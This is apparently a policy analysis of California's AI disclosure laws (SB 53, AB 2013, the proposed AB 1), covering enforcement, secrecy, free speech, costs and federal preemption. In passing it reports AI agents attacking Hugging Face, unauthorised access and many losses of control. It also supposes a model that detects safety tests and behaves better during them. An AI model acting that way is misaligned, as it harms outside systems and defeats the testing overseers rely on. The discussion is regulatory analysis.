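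A fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter a large developer that is in a hurry. Suppose a new model would raise a company's quarterly revenue of $17 billion by 1%, and a safety test the company has promised would delay the release by a week. The delay would cost about $13 million in revenue, 13 times the largest fine for skipping the test. And the company would pay the fine only if someone noticed the violation, the Attorney General sued and a court agreed.

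Reputation adds more pressure for some failures than for others. The attack on Hugging Face made headlines around the world, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. A missing tier in a long system card is much easier to ignore. OpenAI had already faced one public accusation under SB 53 in February, but it still went on to release three models without the tiers.

Litigation probably worries companies more than SB 53's fines do. A trial can expose internal documents, as tobacco litigation did, and a court can order a company to change its methods. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public. US securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in the offering documents, so an exaggerated safety claim there could cost far more than $1 million. But shareholders can recover only their own losses, and a company could mislead the public about a danger without harming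 its investors.

These outside pressures are strongest after a visible disaster. For routine failures, such as a skipped test or an incomplete report, SB 53 relies on its own penalties, which are too small for the companies it was written for. A fine based on revenue, as in the EU, would grow with the companies.

### Whether agencies can keep up

Reading what developers publish is feasible. Suppose five large developers each release six models a year, each with a 200-page system card. At 20 pages an hour, one person could read all 6,000 pages in about 300 hours, or less than two months of full-time work. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use would add only 20 documents a year if each company sent one every quarter.

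Verifying companies' disclosures takes a lot of work. After Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access, it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic then used Claude to review. It found no other cases as serious as the four already known. Repeating that review by hand, at one minute per transcript, would take state officials about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for around 77 full-time staff.

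An agency would therefore need its own AI tools, or it would have to accept searches in which a company uses a model to look for that model's own misconduct. It would also need people who can tell whether a search was well designed, and they can earn much more at the companies they would be checking. California's emergency office was still writing procedures for AI incidents in August. Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one extra employee to enforce its law on automated decisions.

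The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers under Bonta. California can evidently assemble a team for one important case, but it could not assemble one to check every system card.

Random checks would let a handful of technical staff monitor the disclosures of all the large developers. Tax authorities audit only a fraction of returns, and the chance of an audit still gives other taxpayers a reason to be honest. An agency could pick two or three claims from each system card, such as the length of an outside test or the share of attacks that a model resisted, and ask for the records behind them. California would first have to give an agency the power to demand those records routinely, without waiting for an incident or a lawsuit.

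## Secrecy, free speech and cost as limits on disclosure

An agency that can demand developers' records would soon hold some that it should not publish. A note about a gap in a company's monitoring helps an evaluator judge the company, but it also shows an attacker where to get in. Developers also want to keep information from competitors and people who might sue them.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's argument that even a partial account of its data sources could tell rivals what to collect for their own models. This is plausible because a rival that learns which data worked can skip months of experiments. But companies claim trade secrets freely when nobody tests the claims. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug makers to explain large price increases to the state. By May 2020, they had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112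 reports, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon. The drug makers' association put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but it had never done so.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about known vulnerabilities in the software they use to train models. A list of these vulnerabilities would also help someone steal a model. Filing it in confidence reduces that risk, but if five developers send their lists to one office, a thief could get all five by breaking into that office.

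Fear of lawsuits can stop a company from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. SB 53 has no such protection. But with a safe harbour, someone harmed by an AI agent could lose the best evidence against its developer. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims obtain the logs behind it, so that they could still prove their case, though at greater expense.

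### Redactions and confidential reports

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Suppose a developer blacks out a paragraph about how it detects sabotage by its models, and labels the gap "detection method, withheld for cybersecurity". Readers can tell roughly what is missing, but not whether the secrecy is justified. No official has to approve the redaction, and the company keeps the original to itself unless the Attorney General demands it.

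A developer can also avoid redacting information by leaving it out from the start, since a vague sentence about sabotage may be enough to comply with SB 53. The developer then doesn't have to justify a redaction or store the original text. The redaction rule therefore works best where the law requires specific facts, because a missing fact is then easy to notice.

A rule that companies keep records for five years may be too short for lawsuits, even though five years is a long time in AI. The tobacco companies settled with the states about four decades after some of their internal research, so under a five-year rule they could have legally destroyed much of the evidence.

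Californians normally have a right to see state records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from the internal use of models, and whistleblowers' reports. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the legislature says that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is weaker once a company has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no end date and covers whole reports, including passages that would be harmless to release.

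The exemption protects officials as well as companies. If the emergency office received a clear warning and ignored it, journalists would have no right under the records law to see it. The state could reduce this problem by releasing each report after two years, with current security details and trade secrets removed.

### Different details for different readers

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would give each group of recipients only what it needs:

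| Information | Government | Other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, computing power, data, and current and planned uses | Yes | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes, with the company's name | Yes, without the name where it could damage the company's reputation |
| Safeguards, security standards and internal procedures | Yes | Yes |

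Developers would receive information only if they also contributed some, which would give them a reason to take part. Access would also vary among government bodies. For example, a biosecurity agency might receive results on biological weapons that other agencies do not.

If OpenAI had used this system to promptly share the warning signs its staff saw in late May 2026 as a near miss, Anthropic might have searched its own logs in June instead of late July. The report would have described what the agents did without revealing how OpenAI had trained them.

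Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are hard to draw. A technique for aligning a model is a safeguard that rivals should see, but it can also make the model more capable, so it is commercially sensitive. They concede that removing a company's name may not hide its identity.

The public loses the most under this design because it does not receive the disclosures. Experts could still find weaknesses, and governments could act on them. But customers could not compare developers, and a watchdog such as the Midas Project could not check a company's documents against each other. The proposal makes sense as an addition to public system cards but would be a poor substitute for them.

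### When a duty to disclose becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. The outcome of a challenge to a disclosure requirement often depends on which of three tests the court applies.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception. Other rules on commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a sale, face intermediate scrutiny, so the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts usually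 apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

A required statement can be true and still fall outside the lenient *Zauderer* test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The court refused to apply the test because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

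In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the law made the companies express opinions on contested questions in terms chosen by the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it also applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to report on how online services might harm children. Those reports were confidential, so a reporting requirement can face strict scrutiny even when only the government receives the document.

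The Ninth Circuit went the other way in the Oregon drug case. It held that reports on drug prices were commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny, because they did not force companies to take a political or ideological position. It noted that governments routinely require reports, such as those on injuries from medical devices. It also favoured a general rule that reports to a government should not face strict scrutiny unless they force companies to take such a position, but left that question open.

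The closest precedent for AI risk reports is a ruling of 9 November 2026 on two Californian climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a divided panel allowed the state to make companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as facts about a company's operations that matter to investors. But it found that a separate duty to report climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and judgements about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. The ruling is preliminary, and further review is likely.

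The court in that case gave weight to evidence that disclosure works. It credited studies that found companies cut emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report their own emissions, and it criticised the state for having no such evidence on emissions by suppliers and customers. California has no comparable figure for SB 53.

The court also suggested that the state could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring the risk reports. A direct limit on conduct can be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a disclosure rule, though legislators often see disclosure as the milder option. By the same logic, requiring models to pass a certain test before release might raise fewer free-speech problems than requiring companies to explain what they think the risks are.

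### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI argues that AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, compels speech and should face strict scrutiny. It also calls the law too vague and says that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures, that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

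On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He said the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. In the order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win under that test. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

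The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional. Meanwhile, developers must keep publishing their summaries.

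The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, supports the state on the free-speech claim in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. It argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law modest on its face but thinks the case is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

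OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This reveals few secrets, but it also does little to help anyone compare systems, which is one of the interests California relies on in its defence. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

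### Which AI documents are most exposed

An incident report is probably the safest of the main documents from a free speech challenge. It goes to the government and mostly records past facts, such as the date and what happened. Aviation, medicine and many other industries file similar reports. But a developer must explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, which may require an opinion on whether catastrophic risk has increased. Reports about unreleased models could also be a problem if a court holds that reports must qualify as commercial speech to avoid strict scrutiny, because those incidents have little to do with any sale.

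A training-data summary is somewhat more exposed to free-speech challenges because companies must publish it themselves. But it concerns the company's own product, and most of it is factual. The size of a dataset, for example, is closer to an emissions figure than to an opinion on hate speech.

The safety framework required by SB 53 is the disclosure most open to a free speech challenge, because large developers must use it to describe how they decide which capabilities could be catastrophic and which safeguards are adequate. These are predictions and judgements, like those in the climate-risk reports. The public and confidential summaries of risk assessments are open to challenge for the same reason.

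California would still have good arguments, though a court could reasonably decide either way. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in concrete terms, such as more than 50 deaths, and lets companies describe their approach in their own words. A company's framework covers its own models and binds its conduct, whereas the climate-risk reports covered events far outside a company's control. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help build a biological weapon, though people disagree about how likely it is to do so.

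If a court struck down the framework duty, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the statute provides that its other provisions would stay in force. The legislature could also make the law safer from legal challenge by requiring more facts, such as which tests a developer ran and how many people reviewed the results, which are also easier for outsiders to check. However, a list of completed tests reveals less about future dangers, which are the main reason for frameworks.

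Lawfare argues that drafting choices matter more than many policymakers assume and that the ruling on AB 2013 may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

### What compliance costs

Cost is a common objection to disclosure laws. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports that opponents of those laws warned of massive costs to businesses. The official estimate for Biden's proposed frontier AI reporting rule was only a few hundred hours a year for each company, but it excluded the cost of any safety tests.

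A rough calculation shows how disclosure costs differ between large and small companies. At an assumed average of $200 an hour for staff and lawyers, a large developer that spends 2,500 hours writing its first safety framework under SB 53 would pay $500,000. It would then pay another $500,000 a year for 300 hours updating the framework, 300 hours on each of six transparency reports, and 100 hours on each of four summaries for the state. A three-person start-up that adapts an open model and has to comply only with AB 2013 would pay $8,000 for 40 hours on its first training-data summary, then $12,000 a year for six updates of 10 hours each. The hours are also assumptions, and they exclude testing.

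| | Large developer under SB 53 | Start-up under AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Repeated cost per year | $500,000 | $12,000 |
| Repeated cost as a share of the company's size | At most 0.1% of revenue, if revenue is above $500 million | 2% of a $600,000 budget |

The start-up pays far less in total but 20 times as much relative to its size. Even if the large developer needed five times as many hours, it would spend no more than 0.5% of its revenue. A company that already publishes detailed system cards also has less extra work to do.

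The start-up's recurring costs depend on how often it changes its product. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary for each substantial update, which can include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). A company that fine-tunes its model every week might have to update its summary 50 times a year.

Paperwork may not be the largest burden on big developers. Illinois will add an annual audit, and staff who answer auditors' questions cannot spend that time on safety research. Delays to a release could be a larger burden still, though SB 53 does not require developers to wait for approval before a release.

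### Conflicting state rules

Before SB 53 passed, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to a mid-2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Critics including the Reason Foundation also object more broadly to every state writing its own rules.

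So far the three frontier laws differ but mostly don't contradict each other. For example, a company can report a critical safety incident on time in both California and New York by meeting New York's shorter deadline. But it still has to file twice and pay lawyers to check both laws. With 20 such laws, that work would be considerable, and a small legal team could easily miss a deadline.

Secrecy rules are harder to reconcile across states. If California lets a developer redact a detail but another state requires the developer to publish it, the secret is lost everywhere, so the least protective state in effect decides for all the others.

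SB 53 avoids some conflicts by overriding any rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. But California cannot stop other states from passing their own laws, and only Congress could impose a single national rule.

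### Whether disclosure protects incumbents

Some critics suspect that large AI companies support regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more. Anthropic backed SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. Both already employ lawyers, security staff and safety researchers, whereas a new competitor would have to hire them. If required disclosures also lead corporate customers to expect a 200-page system card, a start-up without one may lose sales even if the law does not require it to publish one.

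The legislature anticipated this objection. It wrote that SB 53 should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and placed most of the duties on large developers. A start-up that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can also afford to publish the seven basic facts in a transparency report. Incumbents may also have an innocent reason to support the law, since a company that already discloses its risks would like its rivals to do the same.

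Disclosure can also help challengers. If xAI is right that training-data summaries reveal useful methods, smaller companies stand to learn the most from the leaders' summaries. Critics who argue that disclosure gives away the leaders' secrets can't easily also argue that it protects the leaders from competition, unless complying costs newcomers more than the information is worth to them.

The information-sharing system that Kolt and colleagues propose could favour incumbents more than SB 53 does. Only developers that contribute information about their incidents and safeguards would see what the others share, so a start-up with no frontier model might have little to offer and receive nothing. A government could avoid this by letting small companies see the safety information without contributing, provided they can keep it secure.

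Of California's two laws, AB 2013 is more vulnerable to the argument that disclosure rules favor incumbents, because it has no exemption for small companies. Exempting developers below a certain revenue would remove most of the burden, but it would also let many small companies that adapt models for sensitive uses, such as hiring, withhold information about their training data.

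## How the duties are revised, and whether that makes them adaptable

Exempting small companies from AB 2013 would take a new vote in California's legislature. Supporters of disclosure duties argue that such laws need fewer of these votes than fixed safety standards do, because they can keep up with AI in other ways. When they call the duties adaptable, they may mean any of four things:

- Companies can change their safety methods without breaking the law.
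- Regulators can change the rule.
- The rule can give way to a better one.
- Reports made under the rule can persuade legislators to strengthen or weaken it.

A law can have one of these properties and lack the others, because each relies on its own legal device:

| Property | Legal device | Who decides | How fast | Must a legislature act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can change their methods | Updates to the safety framework under SB 53 | The company | At once, with published reasons within 30 days | No |
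| Regulators can change the rule | California's yearly review of definitions | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Months or years | Yes |
| Regulators can change the rule | EU power to amend the AI Act's compute thresholds | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts the change | No |
| Regulators can change the rule | Revision of the EU's Code of Practice | The AI Office, working with experts and companies | The first version took about nine months | No |
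| The rule can give way to a better one | Approval of federal incident-reporting rules in place of SB 53's | California's Office of Emergency Services | As long as it takes to adopt a regulation | No |
| Reports can lead to new law | Annual reports to California's legislature from January 2027 | The legislature | At least part of a legislative session | Yes |

### When companies revise their own frameworks

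SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer can also change the framework at any other time.

Disclosure duties adapt fastest when the statute lets developers choose their own safety tests. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model can detect a standard safety test and behaves better than usual during it. The developer can switch to another test that day. If the statute had named the old test, the developer would have to keep running it until the legislature changed the law.

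A developer can use the same freedom to lower its standards. Suppose its framework gives outside testers 20 days with each new model, and a competitor announces a launch. On a plain reading of SB 53, the developer could cut the 20 days to five on 1 June, release its model on 6 June and publish the change on 1 July, 25 days after the release. Legislators could prevent this delay by requiring developers to publish any change that reduces protection before they act on it.

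*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that developers can revise their safety commitments at will. It proposes minimum federal standards that the government would update on a fixed cycle. Developers could replace one technique with another, but each update would have to keep the public at least as safe as the previous standards did. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar complaint, that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", and calls for a federal body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

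A ban on weaker promises would give companies another reason to promise little from the start. ARI's plan reduces that problem because the government sets the minimum. But officials would need enough expertise to judge whether a new technique is as safe as the old one.

### When regulators revise the rule

The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. Three of the five criteria it must consider concern how easily companies and outsiders can tell who is covered. The other two, according to the text reproduced by AGORA, are the thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies.

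The department can only recommend changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* describes an earlier version of the bill under which the government could update the thresholds as technology evolved. Critics of SB 1047 had argued that it could become obsolete if nobody could add other measures to its threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The review also covers only the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not cover "critical safety incident", the definition that kept the Hugging Face attack out of SB 53's reporting system, so it does not have to address the law's most visible failure of 2026.

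The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition of frontier AI should change as the technology does. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that regulators will probably struggle to keep the criteria in such definitions current, and suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead. A legislature could give companies some certainty by letting officials move a compute threshold only within a fixed range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and only after public notice.

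Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute thresholds, including the 10^25 threshold, without reopening the whole Act, so that they keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

The Code of Practice is also easier to change than the Act. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates revisions. But companies choose whether to sign the Code, so a much stricter version might lose signatories. Companies that left would still have to obey the Act, as does Meta, which has not signed, but officials would have to check each company's alternative way of complying.

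### When a federal rule could replace California's

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it addresses catastrophic risk and its requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of SB 53's incident rules. If the developer breaks the federal requirements, it also violates SB 53. Designation could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it.

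This would save companies from filing two similar reports. But California could lose information, because the federal document doesn't have to require companies to report to the state. If the federal requirements later became too weak, the emergency office would have to withdraw its approval.

The office does not yet have a good candidate to approve. No federal rule specifically requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents. In autumn 2026, the White House and several companies released a document that *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. The federal arrangement for early access to models is also voluntary, and the administration has not published it, so California would struggle to show that the arrangement is as strict as SB 53.

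### Acting too early or too late

Legislators who regulate a technology before they understand it may write rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait for proof of danger, the harm may come first. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" and argue that SB 53 eases it by producing evidence for later policies.

Suppose a legislature does not know whether AI models will help novices build biological weapons. It could ban the release of any model that scores above 60% on a particular test, but the test might be a poor one, or 60% might be the wrong limit. If it instead required developers to publish their results, a mistake would do much less harm. After two years, legislators would have a record that could justify a ban, a different test or no further action.

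In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Radical Optionality* argues that reporting requirements also let governments build expertise in collecting and analysing information about frontier AI. That expertise would leave officials better prepared for an emergency, even if the first reports contained nothing alarming.

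These arguments are convincing about the consequences of a mistake but less so about evidence, because a disclosure law produces useful evidence only if companies must report the right facts and someone can check them. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", but the statute gives officials few ways to verify. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

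Demands for evidence can also become an excuse for delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments may neglect some risks if they demand too much proof before acting. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to hold off regulation. But they still want evidence, and think the first AI rules should help people find and study risks. Their argument supports disclosure duties, but not waiting to see what those duties reveal before doing anything else.

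California's first annual incident report may contain no incidents if the emergency office decides that no event in 2026 met SB 53's definition. An opponent of stronger rules could then misuse the report as evidence of a safe year, even though OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

### Principles and rules

A legislature must also decide how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules are easier and less expensive to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty, but they adapt less well, so they can soon become outdated, and they can encourage box-ticking.

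Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how companies follow them, and urgently building up the government's expertise. Over time, the requirements should probably become more specific.

SB 53's framework duty follows the first part of this advice, since developers decide what to do about each required subject. California has done much less about oversight and expertise. Without close oversight, companies judge for themselves whether they comply with a principle.

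The definition of a critical safety incident is closer to a rule than to a principle, and it became outdated in less than a year. Arnold and Llerena propose a principle based on how much an event could change officials' understanding of the risks. Such a principle would have covered the attack, but companies would have had to guess what the state wanted them to report.

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions, and say that more rules might be better if these turn out to be wrong. They assume, for example, that AI risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The first assumption still holds, but the second is weaker than it was in 2024, because leading developers now have about three years' experience with safety frameworks. Some precautions are also basic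 enough to become rules now. A law could, for instance, require developers to log every outside connection from a test environment, which an inspector could easily check.

### What changed after the Hugging Face attack

Events in the summer of 2026 tested how quickly new evidence can change a disclosure law. The dates below are counted from OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible.

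| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 10 August | A state official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report | 20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to amend SB 53 | 31 |
| 31 August | The legislative session ends | 41 |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom orders recommendations for changing the law | 59 |
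| 18 November | The recommendations come out | 120 |
| 7 December | Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1 | 139 |

After 139 days, the legislature had a bill, but SB 53 had not changed. If another developer's agents had done the same thing on 8 December, that developer would still have had no clear duty to report it.

The legislature did pass other AI bills before its session ended. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Newsom had signed several on chatbots and independent audits. But the audit bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dated from early 2025, so they were not a response to the attack.

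Much of the delay came from the legislative calendar. The legislature moved faster in 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a broad transparency bill. Governor Newsom signed the bill 82 days later, and it took effect 94 days after that. The 2026 attack came too near the end of a session for legislators to draft and debate a similar bill.

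The legislature could have met sooner if Newsom had called a special session. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged him to call one or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. But most bills that California passes in 2027 will take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after the attack. A bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house agree that it is urgent.

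That may be too slow. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors AB 1, thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). If he is right, a rule that starts in 2028 could miss the period when it would matter most.

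SB 53's reports also did little to bring about the new bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) acknowledges that much of what people know about the recent incidents came from companies' voluntary reporting. Outside investigators and the Attorney General's subpoenas supplied more. SB 53 instead helped by giving legislators a specific definition that had failed and an official who had to explain why, and repairing a definition is easier than writing a first law after a crisis.

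### OpenAI's request and AB 1

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it asked California to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems, during training and testing. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could help OpenAI keep its lead, because competitors might find them harder to afford. This is plausible, since OpenAI said that its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it would gain if the law imposed the same costs and delays on its rivals.

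A proposal can benefit a company and still be good policy. Better monitoring during tests addresses the failure that let OpenAI's agents attack other systems for days. The request does not prove that OpenAI wanted to hurt competitors, and legislators can judge the proposal without knowing OpenAI's motives.

AB 1 goes well beyond what OpenAI requested:

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
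| Compute threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
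| Risk assessment before internal use | Depends on the company's framework | Required |
| Independent oversight | Not required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| State power in an emergency | None under SB 53 | Orders to disclose information or suspend a model's training, use or release |

The bill would also expand the incident definition to include the summer's losses of control. Its lower compute threshold would match the EU's and cover many of the strong models that SB 53 misses. Bauer-Kahan proposed the lower threshold about three weeks before the Department of Technology's first recommendations were due, so the formal review did not prompt the change.

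Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, rejects the charge that such bills would protect the leading companies. He argues that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This answers the charge well for a small start-up that adapts someone else's model, but less well for a new laboratory that spends $150 million a year on frontier research and has no sales. SB 53 exempts that laboratory from the heaviest duties, but AB 1 would not.

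Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. Newsweek reports that developers would have to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check the figures, and the emergency office could limit the share that goes to frontier research. Officials would therefore have a direct use for the reports, which would include the share that the state could limit.

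AB 1 has powerful supporters, including the Attorney General and the Speaker of the Assembly, but legislators could still weaken it. They cut SB 53 back before passing it.

### Whether disclosure takes the place of stronger rules

Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Companies can encourage this belief by pointing to their published frameworks whenever someone proposes a binding limit.

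California's experience is some evidence against this objection. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 little more than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, and wrote it as a revision of the earlier law. But the pressure for change came only after a widely reported attack. A danger that develops quietly, such as the gradual automation of a company's research, might not create the same pressure even if the confidential reports described it well.

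Legislators can also weaken AI laws without waiting for reports. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower one before the original had taken effect, and the EU postponed its rules for hiring tools before they applied, so neither had evidence of how the duties worked in practice. Evidence from disclosure may improve a later law, but legislators often change laws for other reasons.

### How federal law could freeze or erase state duties

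Congress could copy SB 53 into federal law and stop states from going further. The whole country would then have the same duties, but they would be harder to change. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update its law, whereas Congress can take years even when most people agree a change is needed. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let agencies set new standards.

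Congress could also override the state laws without adopting equivalent duties. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so its duties could lapse without California repealing them.

Neither had happened by early December 2026. The most prominent proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that the sponsors have not formally introduced it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026) lists among its sources, has been introduced in the House. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

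The draft would probably override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as AB 1 if it passes. Colorado's rules on hiring tools might survive, because they mainly concern how organisations use AI. If the compute used to train notable models kept growing 4.3-fold a year, it would be about 80 times as high by the end of the three-year override. California is now trying to change its frontier law in response to a new kind of incident, and it could not make such changes while the override lasted.

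Supporters of a single national rule reasonably object to separate state rules. Patrick McLaughlin of the Hoover Institution calls this "the 50-state tollbooth problem", after the many tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

Khan examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to write the main state requirements into federal law and override state law. ARI would instead let companies that meet the federal standards skip equivalent or weaker state requirements, while states could still adopt stronger ones. Under ARI's plan, companies would face fewer duplicate duties but could not count on a single national limit.

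ARI's plan would also have the regulator review the compute threshold at fixed intervals, and the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would force Congress to reconsider the law, but a divided Congress could let it expire without a replacement.
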